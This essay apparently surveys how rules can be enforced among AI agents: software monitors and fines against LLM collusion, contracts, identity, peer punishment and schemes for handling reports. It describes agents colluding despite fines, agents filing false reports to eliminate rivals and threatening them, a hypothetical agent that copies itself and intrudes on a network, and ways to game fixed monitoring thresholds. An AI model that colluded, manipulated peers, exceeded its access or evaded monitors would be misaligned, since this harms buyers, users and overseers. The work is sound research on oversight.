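To make a rule enforceable among several parties, an institution must ensure that someone states the rule, detects breaches, judges them, penalises them and revises the rule when it no longer fits. A single body doesn't have to do all five, and the two models divide the work differently.

| Function | Two buyers and a seller | The law merchant |
| --- | --- | --- |
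| State | The body publishes its rules and past rulings | Traders already agree on what cheating is |
| Detect | Everyone sees each delivery, and the buyer complains | The victim complains |
| Rule | The body says whether the delivery was wrongful | The judge decides the complaint |
| Penalise | Both buyers boycott the seller | The cheat pays damages, or other traders shun it |
| Revise | The body can change its rules | Not part of the model |

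Both models rely on victims to report breaches. A skipped safety test may have no victim until something goes wrong, and the victim may never learn the cause. A rule about testing therefore needs inspectors, whistleblowers or some other source of information.

A group needs to be able to revise its rules because they go out of date. Hadfield and Weingast treat the ability to choose rules deliberately as part of what separates law from norms that grow out of practice. A test designed for one generation of AI models may show little about the next, and a group that couldn't change a rule requiring that test would have to punish harmless breaches or stop enforcing it. Changing a rule doesn't undermine deterrence the way forgiving a past breach does, provided the parties can't apply the new rule to something one of them has already done.

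## What happens when a central system states and applies the rules for AI agents?

The operator of a platform for AI agents can build most of an institution into its software. The software can display the rules, check every move against them and deduct fines, so enforcement doesn't depend on a victim complaining or on other agents joining a boycott. Computer scientists designed such systems long before agents ran on language models.

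### Electronic institutions

The researchers who developed these systems in the 2000s called them electronic institutions. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) explains the idea with a Spanish fish market. An agent enters the market in a role, such as buyer or auctioneer, and moves through a fixed network of meetings for registration, bidding and payment. At each point in a meeting, it can send only certain messages. For example, a buyer can bid while the auction is open but not after the auctioneer has declared a winner.

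In one version of a central system, programs called governors stood between the agents and passed on only permitted messages, an approach called regimentation. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, thought this restricted the agents too much. They let agents break some rules and added software to detect and punish violations. In their example, an agent that smokes loses 50 credits. A designer could also make it a violation for an enforcer to leave another violation unpunished, which is one answer to second-order free riding, where agents leave the work of punishing to others.

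Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, added other sanctions, including a lower reputation score, the loss of a permission or role, and expulsion. They also let the system itself apply some sanctions. Because the system had no discretion, agents could be sure that certain breaches would be penalized, barring software failures. In their example, an auctioneer must lower the price if nobody has accepted it within a set time. If the auctioneer does not, the system can announce the lower price itself and reduce the auctioneer's reputation, and the auctioneer has to pay a fine.

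The designers allowed for agents that were uncooperative or even impossible to understand. Aldewereld and colleagues assumed that an institution could neither see nor control an agent's internal state, so it had to judge the agent by its observable behaviour. But they assumed that agents would communicate in a formal language with shared meanings, and d'Inverno and colleagues assumed that agents could affect one another only through the institution's messages. Agents built on language models write ordinary sentences, which are harder to classify, and may have other ways to affect one another. Fornara and Colombetti also assumed that agents could reason about sanctions. Experiments would have to show whether language models respond to sanctions in practice.

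### A market with published penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether a similar system could stop agents from colluding in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by an agent, sell products A and B and decide each round how much of each to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product is $100 minus half the number of units on sale. Firm 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs.

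| | Each firm makes | Price of both products | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firms compete | About 47 of its cheaper product and 27 of the other | $63 | $1,444 |
| The firms divide the market | 60 of its cheaper product and none of the other | $70 | $1,800 |

Dividing the market is a form of cooperation between the firms. If Firm 2 broke the arrangement by making 20 units of A, it would gain $200 and cost Firm 1 $600. Repeated play can keep both firms from breaking it, but buyers then pay higher prices. In an earlier experiment, Lin and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came to divide this kind of market without exchanging messages or being told to collude.

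In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases that training each agent well isn't enough. Each agent follows its operator's instruction to make money, and the harm comes from how the agents respond to each other.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rules beyond an instruction to maximise long-run profit. In the second, their prompts also prohibited them from colluding, dividing the market or restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, software enforced rules against collusion.

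At the start of each run with enforcement, the software published a file called the manifest, which stayed fixed until the run ended. The manifest listed the penalties, the five states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined, credited and suspended) and the permitted moves between those states. Each round's prompt included a notice that gave the agents both firms' current status and explained how to recover from a penalty.

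A program called the Oracle, which used no language model, compared the firms' output and market shares with fixed thresholds. It flagged firms that changed their output in step, output that stayed too similar across firms, products that one firm dominated, and firms that concentrated on one product. If the figures crossed a threshold, the Oracle opened a case containing the evidence and the relevant rule. Rules in the manifest then determined the required change of status.

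A second program, the Controller, checked that the manifest allowed this change, applied the penalty and recorded everything in a log where entries could be added but not altered. Each entry included a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor could check exactly which rules had been applied. Nobody could revise the rules during a run, but the designers could publish a new manifest for the next one.

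### From evidence to sanction

Suppose the two firms divide the market, with Firm 1 making only A. If the Oracle flags Firm 1, its case proceeds as follows:

1. The Oracle records that Firm 1 makes only one product and has all the sales of it, and opens a case for a probable violation of the rule that firms must choose their quantities independently.
2. The Controller changes Firm 1's status from active to warned. This costs Firm 1 nothing, but the next notice announces that it is under review and advises it to diversify.
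3. If Firm 1 carries on, the Controller fines it 35% of its profit for the round. It keeps $1,170 of its $1,800, which is less than the $1,444 it would earn by competing.
4. Repeated violations raise the fine to 75% and then 100% of profit. A long enough streak leads to a suspension, during which Firm 1 can't produce anything.
5. If Firm 1 diversifies for two rounds in a row, it earns a credit that it can use to lower its fine by one level.

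As in the contribution game, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from breaking the rule, which here is about $356 a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, so it would deter a self-interested firm if the Controller imposed it in more than about 56% of the rounds in which the firm colluded. For a 100% fine, the threshold would be only about 20% of those rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published firms' notices from several runs. In one, a firm under review in round 5 had completed one clean round and needed another for relief. In a run with GPT-5 Mini, a firm had paid $3,028 in fines by round 25 and faced a penalty rate of 100%, but its notice still showed no clean rounds. Fines therefore didn't make every agent comply quickly.

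### What enforcement changed

The researchers ran each regime 90 times. They used three fairly small models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), against copies of themselves and against one another. They gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), according to how much more the firms specialised and dominated their products than competing firms would. With these costs, a competing firm devotes about 64% of its output to its cheaper product. A firm that devoted more than about 84% to one product would reach tier 4.

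| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier for all six combinations of models, by 0.86 to 1.73. If enforcement had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

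The penalties seem to have worked more by correcting agents than by deterring them. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. An agent that worked out the consequences beforehand would have had little reason to incur several fines. In the long experiments of Gächter and colleagues, people also needed some time before the threat of punishment was enough by itself.

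### Weaknesses of the experiment

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. Agents under the written prohibition saw the same text every round, while agents under enforcement also received regular feedback on whether they were complying and advice on what to change. Some of the improvement may have come from this information, which would have taken far fewer resources to provide than a system of fines. A fourth regime with the same feedback and advice but no fines would have helped separate the effect of the information from that of the fines.

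The Oracle also used some of the same measures as the collusion tiers, so the agents faced penalties for the patterns the researchers counted. Firms can raise prices in other ways. Suppose each firm makes 38 units of its cheaper product and 22 of the other. The price of both products rises to $70, as high as when the firms divide the market completely, and each firm earns $1,580, or $136 more than by competing. But the firms are no more specialised than competing firms, so the run would score tier 0. The Oracle might detect it if both firms cut their output at once, but it could miss a gradual change. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

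A threshold can also catch innocent firms. If the products cost $40 and $70 to make instead of $40 and $50, each firm would sell only its cheaper product even under ordinary competition. Thresholds set for the original costs would treat this as collusion. Hadfield and Weingast also thought parties should be able to argue their case, but these firms had no way to do so.

The profits raise a further doubt about what the tiers measure. Two competing firms would earn about $2,889 a round between them, so the $79,829 the agents earned without rules equals about 28 rounds of competitive profits. If these runs lasted longer than that, as Lin and colleagues' 50-round experiment did, the agents earned less than competing firms would have, even though they divided the market. They may have specialised but still produced too much to keep prices high, as Lin and colleagues' agents often did. Profits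 were lower under enforcement, but the fines also came out of profits, so the drop doesn't show how much buyers gained.

The setting made enforcement easier in other ways. There were only two firms, they couldn't message each other, and the Oracle had exact figures for everything they produced. On a real platform, agents might make side deals elsewhere, and a careless safety test or a misleading message doesn't show up as a number. The researchers were also testing their own framework. They chose the fines and credits after trial runs in the same market, then settled on them before collecting the final results. Fixing them in advance guards against picking the most favourable runs afterwards, but the same settings might work less well in another market.

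The experiment is still good evidence that a system of monitoring, notices and fines changed the agents' behaviour when a prohibition alone barely did, but weaker evidence that such a system would protect buyers from agents that look for loopholes.

### Contracts that agents cannot break

Agents can also choose their own penalties in advance. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that sets payments between agents based on what each of them does. The contract takes effect only if all the agents accept it, and the payments then happen automatically.

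Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Under the contract, any agent that defects pays the other 1.5. A lone defector now loses 1.5, so it would do better to cooperate and lose 1. An agent facing a defector would also do better to cooperate, because it would lose 1.5 instead of 2. Both should therefore accept the contract and cooperate.

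A similar contract would work in the contribution game if an agent that withheld had to pay the others more than the 6 units it gained.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If all the agents can see everything that happens and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats gives them the highest possible total reward. However, the division may be unfair. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −2 without a contract and −1 if both cooperate. The proposer can therefore write a contract that also transfers 1 unit of reward from the other agent to itself. The other agent then ends with −2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer ends with 0.

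They also trained groups of two, four and eight agents by trial and error in several simulated environments. In one, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents neglect it, but under a contract one agent can give another some of its reward for each polluted square it cleans. With a training method designed for contracts, the agents' combined reward in the more complex environments came close to or exceeded that of a single controller running all of them.

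This design assumes that contracts are enforced but doesn't explain how. Agents can take any action, but they can't avoid the payments, so they have no way to break a contract. Outside a simulation, somebody would have to observe what the agents did and hold their money. A platform could do this by collecting the largest possible payment from each agent before the contract began.

Later work applied the idea to language models. According to *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024), Yocum and colleagues found in 2023 that language-model agents could negotiate contracts that promoted cooperation.

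Voluntary contracts can't replace rules that protect outsiders, because "the highest total reward" counts only the rewards of the agents in the game. The two firms in the collusion experiment would never sign a contract against dividing the market, but they would have good reason to sign one that required it. A firm would gain $200 by breaking the arrangement, so a contract that made it pay the other firm $250 for doing so would be enough to deter it. A platform that enforced every contract its agents wrote would make collusion easier.

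### Finding out which institution has authority

In the collusion experiment, the agents had only one set of rules to follow. An agent that moves between platforms may find several bodies claiming authority, some of which may influence no one. Sarkar and colleagues studied how a newcomer could tell which ones have influence.

The newcomer joins a farming village called Skymeadow and is told to "be a good citizen". Before each harvest, one or more chieftains announce which of five fruits everyone should pick. The other villagers are simple programs. Either they all follow the same chieftain, or there is only one chieftain, whom they all ignore. They criticise anyone who acts differently.

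Sarkar and colleagues gave some newcomers a normative module, which uses the language model to predict whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise a possible action. The module gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the villagers', and the newcomer then picks the fruit least likely to attract criticism. Suppose two chieftains start with equal weight and the module halves a chieftain's weight after each mismatch. If the villagers follow the first and ignore the second, the second will have an eighth of the first's weight after three mismatches.

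When the villagers all ignored their only chieftain, a newcomer with the module still followed the chieftain if there was only one other villager, but almost never did with five. A newcomer without the module often kept obeying the chieftain, even though nobody else did and the villagers criticised the newcomer. When there were several chieftains and the villagers all followed one of them, newcomers with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time, while those without it often failed to settle on that chieftain.

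These tests were small, with three repetitions each, and used 2024 models. Current models may not need a separate module. The villagers' behaviour was also unusually easy to interpret, because they never disagreed or changed their minds. Picking the wrong fruit brought only criticism, so the tests don't show whether the newcomer would have complied if it had something to gain by refusing. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge leaving out the incentives to comply and to punish.

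Like the ignored chieftain, a central system gains no authority from announcing rules if the people or agents who apply penalties follow something else. The Controller avoided this problem because it could take the fines itself. A standards body that publishes rules for agents on platforms it doesn't run would depend on those platforms to apply those rules.

An agent with the module can learn harmful norms, because the module favours whatever the group enforces. If the villagers punished honesty, a newcomer with the module would learn to be dishonest. Sarkar and colleagues warn that agents with this ability might also choose or manipulate institutions for antisocial purposes.

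### Who bears the penalty

In the collusion experiment, each firm kept the same identity for the whole run. If an agent could restart under a new name, it could easily avoid the penalties, because the first step for any firm is a warning with no fine. An agent that received a warning for dividing the market could come back as a new firm with a clean record, and might never pay a fine.

Copying creates a different difficulty, because if a platform removes one copy of an agent, another may continue with the same goal. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can currently create other agents with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which they act. Some of these agents carry out part of a task and then disappear, while others keep running and do their own work.

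In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that offers to speed up its user's slow internet connection. The user accepts with one tap. The agent creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. The connection improves. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the user that the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and none of the remaining systems accepts responsibility for the decision.

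Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity connects each action to a human who can be held responsible. Thick identity distinguishes one agent from another, as a lasting unit with its own consistent goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that misbehaved. A fine on the operator requires only thin identity, while a reputation score or an exclusion requires thick identity to affect an agent.

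*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes a shopping agent that malfunctions and starts sending spam to many services. Each service can cancel the agent's access token, but the agent can still go elsewhere. With a shared identifier, the services could recognise it as the same agent and have it shut down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. This matters when an agent splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

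Identifiers are useful only if agents can't easily discard them. Services could refuse to deal with agents that have none, but an operator could still register a new one after each offence unless registration were costly or tied to a verified person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Identifiers also don't detect breaches. The services could use them to trace spam to the agent that sent it, but the Oracle couldn't use them to determine whether two firms had colluded.

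Operator liability would add a penalty that remains after the agent is deleted. It would fall on someone who can choose a different model, change the instructions or supervise the agent more closely. But operators can't watch everything. Agents act much faster than people can review, as *Law at the Speed of AI* emphasises, and each new copy gives the operator more to supervise. In the story of the slow connection, the homeowner approved a single suggestion and knew almost nothing about what followed. Liability would do more good there if it fell on a company that could have prevented the intrusion, but someone would first have to establish which company's agent made the decision.

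A deposit avoids some of these problems, because the platform already has the money when a breach occurs. Aldewereld and colleagues proposed one for auctions, where a winning bidder might disconnect without paying. Every agent would pay the deposit on entry and get it back when it left, unless the platform had used it to cover an unpaid bid.

The contribution game shows how large a deposit might have to be. An agent gains 6 units by withholding, so exclusion alone can't deter it if its operator can replace it for 1 unit. If the platform catches half of all breaches, the deposit must be more than 11 units. Each breach that is caught then loses the operator more than 12 units, including the replacement, which averages more than 6 units across all breaches. A deposit works even if the agent changes its name, but a large one could keep out small operators who would have behaved well.

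Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which would link the action to the human owners. The agent in charge could give other agents limited powers to act for the company.

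They also expect the company's property to create thick identity. Agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the agents in charge would have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Companies that gave control to agents with different goals would waste their resources and fail. The surviving companies would pursue consistent goals and avoid fines that set those goals back, even if none of their agents cared about obeying the law.

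This is a prediction, and it fits agents with lasting goals better than agents that exist for a single task. An A-corp could also have too little to lose. If it owned only $100, fining the company alone couldn't deter it from a breach worth $1,000. The law would have to require it to hold more money or insurance, or make its owners pay the rest.

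## Can AI agents enforce rules on one another?

The Oracle and the Controller could enforce rules because the market's software recorded every sale and could take each firm's money. Agents that meet elsewhere may have no such overseer, so they would have to watch and punish one another, as the participants in Fehr and Gächter's experiments did. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would pay to punish one another.

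### Agents that can pay to punish

Seven agents built on the same model played 15 rounds of the contribution game. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, as people had in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment. Each agent then put up to 20 tokens into its group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, agents could spend another 20 tokens on one another. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. The agents couldn't talk, and the researchers changed their names every round, so none could build a reputation.

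If all seven agents join one group, an agent that withholds its 20 tokens loses only 4.6 tokens from the pool, for a net gain of 15.4. If each of the other six used one punishment token against it, it would lose 18 tokens, enough to make withholding unprofitable at very little cost to each punisher. An equally strong reward would cost the others 18 tokens per contributor in every round.

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
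| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | Not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each figure is an average over five runs, except o1-preview's, which comes from a single run.

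Llama's agents contributed about as much as people did, but they rewarded one another about 17 times for each time they punished. Rewards waste less, because they move a token from one agent to another, while a punishment token destroys 4 tokens in all. But Llama's agents hardly ever faced a free rider, so their success doesn't show that they could have dealt with one. The o1-mini agents needed enforcement but mostly avoided the group that offered it. They earned about 40 tokens a round, the same as if nobody had contributed. They would have earned 52 if everyone had contributed everything.

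An agent's willingness to punish may also depend little on whether it follows the rule itself. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, let models pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate with someone else. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, punished in all 100, although it never cooperated in 100 trials of a contribution game.

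### Later tests of peer punishment

Punishment has had mixed results in more recent experiments, and in several it did harm. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round contribution game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens out of 20. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, it raised contributions by about 12 tokens.

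At three of the six model sizes, agents punished high contributors more than low ones. People in some cities do this too, partly out of revenge. But two of those three models did it in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge. The largest model tended to punish low contributors more. Teo warns that these patterns also changed with the wording of the prompt, and that the software counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish.

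Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with twelve openly available models. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by about half of what each agent had to give. The models that spent most on punishment also had the largest falls, but punishment may not have caused them, because agents may have punished more when contributions were already dropping. Some models also had little room to improve, since four of the eleven with complete results were contributing at least 97% of their tokens by the last round without punishment.

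*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports the opposite result. One model's agents used punishment in every run and always ended with higher contributions than agents without it. Contributions stayed higher after the initial punishment even though no more followed, much as they did in Gächter and colleagues' long experiments with people.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared paid punishment with other ways of keeping order in a market of 18 traders built on DeepSeek-V3. Each trader made one good, needed two others, and could take a partner's goods without handing over its own. The traders could always talk. From round 51, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, until these made up nearly half the market.

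| What the traders had besides talk | Average honest trader's total gain over 200 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| A mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 |
| The power to cut ties, with public reputation scores | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Nothing | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores alone | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 852 |
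| Paid punishment | 685 |

In the first 50 rounds, before any of the cheating programs had arrived, traders who could pay to punish others earned 41% less than traders who could only talk. Ng and Shen blame second-order free riding for the poor result of paid punishment, but traders who merely left the punishing to others should have earned about as much as those who could only talk. The traders may have punished too much rather than too little, or the run may have been unusual, since Ng and Shen ran each version only once.

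Cutting ties looks more promising as peer enforcement. A trader that stops dealing with a cheat loses only trades it no longer wants, so it has little reason to leave enforcement to others. The mediator did better still, but it is a case of regimentation rather than peer enforcement, because neither trader could cheat once both had handed a trade over to it.

### When agents file false reports

Agents can also report offenders and leave the penalty to the platform. Ye and Steinhardt tested this in their fishing lake setting and two new ones. In one of the new settings, between 16 and 64 marketing agents each write a post to promote a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites. In the other, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer. The agents had to follow rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies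 and a United Nations code for fisheries.

Half the agents in each run were good, and half were one of four kinds of bad agent. The first kind was the models that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code. The other three had ordinary training but different prompts. One prompt told the agents to win at all costs, a stronger version hinted at misusing reports, and another openly ordered it. With three settings, this made twelve combinations.

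An agent could report any other agent, giving a reason, and lost nothing by doing so. In the simplest scheme, called Naive, a single report removed the reported agent for the rest of the run.

The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code used this scheme against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they filed many false reports, and the scheme removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained them to do this or suggested it in a prompt. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, which no good agent did. A few tried to recruit others to file reports or threatened their rivals.

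In the marketing setting, agents have an incentive to remove one another. If 16 agents share 64 votes, each gets 4 on average. Removing one raises the average for the rest to 4.27, whether or not that agent had broken a rule.

On the lake, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Overfishing leaves less for the others, so a selfish agent gains most by reporting the real offenders. But agents prompted to win at all costs accused others indiscriminately even there, and the Naive scheme removed most of the agents within three rounds.

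### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt kept the same penalty and changed how a report led to it:

- Naive removes every agent that anyone reports.
- Checked sends each report to a small language model, the verifier, which reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. It removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- Backfire does the same but removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
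- RepVote keeps a reliability score for each reporter and uses it to decide when to call the verifier.
- EscRepVote does the same but lowers the score by more for each further false report.

Under Checked, the platform has to pay for a check on every report, and a liar loses nothing by filing another false report in the next round. Backfire deters liars but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie.

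RepVote calculates reliability from the number of reports the verifier has accepted (*v*) and rejected (*f*):

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent therefore starts with a reliability of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier examines the target once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target or has to report it repeatedly. After the check, the suspicion score returns to zero and the reliability of every agent that contributed to it changes.

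Under this formula, an agent can mix true reports with false ones and keep a respectable score. Counting each false report three times makes that harder, but an agent that lies half the time still never scores below about a quarter. EscRepVote therefore raises the weight with each false report. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9.

A reporter with two valid and two false reports has a reliability of 4/7, or 0.57, if all reports have equal weight. If each false report counts three times, its reliability is 4/11, or 0.36. With escalating weights, the two false reports together count as 9, and its reliability is 4/14, or 0.29. The differences grow if the reporter continues in the same way.

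| Valid and false reports | Equal weights | Each false report counts three times | Escalating weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 of each | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 5 of each | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 50 of each | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Two such reports trigger a check at 0.57 or 0.36, and three do at 0.29. An agent with two false reports needs 4 valid ones to return to its starting score under equal weights, but 18 under escalating weights. This slow recovery is hard on an honest agent that made two mistakes, though EscRepVote never removes an agent for a mistaken report.

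### How well the schemes worked

Ye and Steinhardt scored each scheme by how many rule-breakers it removed for a given share of rule-followers removed by mistake. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst score in all 12 combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
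| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The first three columns are for the bad agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. No scheme won in all 12 combinations. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of them and first in four, while Backfire came first in five. Backfire did best when prompts hinted at or ordered the misuse of reports, because agents that lie constantly soon get themselves removed. But it did worse than chance in the chatbot setting with the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code.

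A platform that expects heavy abuse might therefore choose Backfire, while one that doesn't know what to expect would be safer with EscRepVote. The verifier's time is a smaller consideration, but EscRepVote used less of it than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations because it ignored many reports from unreliable agents.

### What the simulations leave out

GPT-5-mini judged which agents had broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive model in 81% to 89% of cases. When it erred, it tended to miss violations, so some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false may have been correct. The schemes themselves used a separate and much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to verify reports. When this verifier wrongly rejects a report, an honest reporter loses reliability. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test agents that write their posts to fool the verifier.

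Half the agents were good and half were bad, whereas real agents may follow a rule until they have enough to gain by breaking it. The scores measure whether a scheme removed the right agents, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. A platform would care about both, since agents that never break the rule are the easiest to deal with.

Chatbots also lost nothing by reporting, so they had much less reason to leave it to others. Even so, good chatbots often missed obvious violations in early trials and rarely filed reports, so Ye and Steinhardt added a line to every chatbot's instructions telling it to consider whether its last opponent had broken a rule. An operator that wants its agent to concentrate on winning customers may not add such a line.

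### What peers still need from a centre

The agents in these simulations performed only one of the five functions of an institution, detecting breaches. The platform stated the rules and removed offenders, its verifier judged the reports, and nobody revised the rules during a run. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model do more, because they punish the seller themselves.

Agents need a common rule so that they know what to report or punish. Teo's agents had no rule about how much to contribute, which may help explain why some of them punished those that contributed the most. A stated rule can still be too vague. Ye and Steinhardt's chatbots had to be helpful and accurate, but two honest agents can easily disagree about whether an answer was helpful enough.

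Naive and Checked differ only in whether anyone checks the reports, so comparing them shows the value of a verifier most directly. Among chatbots prompted to win by any means, checking raised the score from 2.18 to 5.07. Even a very small model was useful as the verifier, so the centre need not be large or expensive. But it must be independent of the agents, or the bad ones could approve one another's reports.

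A shared record lets a platform treat an agent's tenth false report differently from its first. But an agent can escape its record, like other penalties, by changing its name, which would take a reporter from 0.29 back to 0.67. A record is also not enough by itself. In Ng and Shen's market, traders with only public reputation scores did slightly worse than traders with only talk. Traders who had scores and could also cut ties did better than both groups.

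Even with all of this, an agent will report a peer's breach only if it has a reason to. Overfishing a lake harms every agent that fishes there, so any of them has a reason to report it, and a marketing agent gains when a dishonest rival disappears. But the two firms that divided a market between them would both lose by reporting it, and the buyers who paid the higher prices weren't among the agents. When a breach benefits all the agents at someone else's expense, the centre has to monitor the agents itself or take reports from outsiders.

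## Could better-trained or more capable agents do without enforcement?

An agent that cared enough about the others would follow a rule that nobody enforced. In the contribution game, an agent that contributes its 10 units loses 6 units overall, and the other three agents gain 12 in total. If it values their gains more than half as much as its own, it contributes whether or not anyone can see what it does. An agent trained to keep its word would also contribute if it had promised to and valued keeping the promise at more than 6 units.

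Even a weaker concern for others would allow smaller penalties. Suppose an agent values the others' gains a quarter as much as its own. Its net loss from contributing is then 3 units instead of 6. If a monitor catches half of all breaches, a fine above 6 units is enough to deter this agent, compared with 12 for a selfish one (provided the fine doesn't go to the other agents).

Enforcement can also hinder agents that would have behaved well. In Ng and Shen's market, traders who could sign binding contracts earned 15% less in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived, than traders who could only talk. Over the whole run, the traders with contracts completed less than a quarter as many trades. Negotiating a contract took several steps, and honest traders gained nothing from penalties they would never have incurred.

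The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes to find out which properties lead to good outcomes when agents interact, and then to test agents for those properties. On this view, developers should work on the agents' character first and use penalties for whatever problems remain.

### What contracts cannot reach

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that in many realistic settings, penalties alone can't produce the best outcome. They call an agent prosocial if it gives weight to others' welfare as well as its own.

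In one of their scenarios, two companies rent out AI models that criminals could use for fraud. Each company decides whether to enforce safeguards and how much work to put into them. A contract between the companies can require safeguards, but outsiders can't see whether a company tunes and monitors them carefully or does only enough to appear compliant. Both companies are better off if both make the effort, but each gains by doing less.

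Huang and colleagues ran scenarios like this with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table gives the share of games in which the pair reached the best joint outcome.

| | Prompted to be selfish | No prompt about goals | Prompted to be prosocial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Agreement without enforcement | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Agreement enforced by software | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

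Selfish agents with an enforced contract mostly took the visible cooperative action, but they often put little effort into it. In a simpler version without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could have been chance. Prosocial prompts and contracts were therefore close substitutes when the contract could cover everything that mattered, but when effort was hidden, the prompts produced cooperation that the contracts did not.

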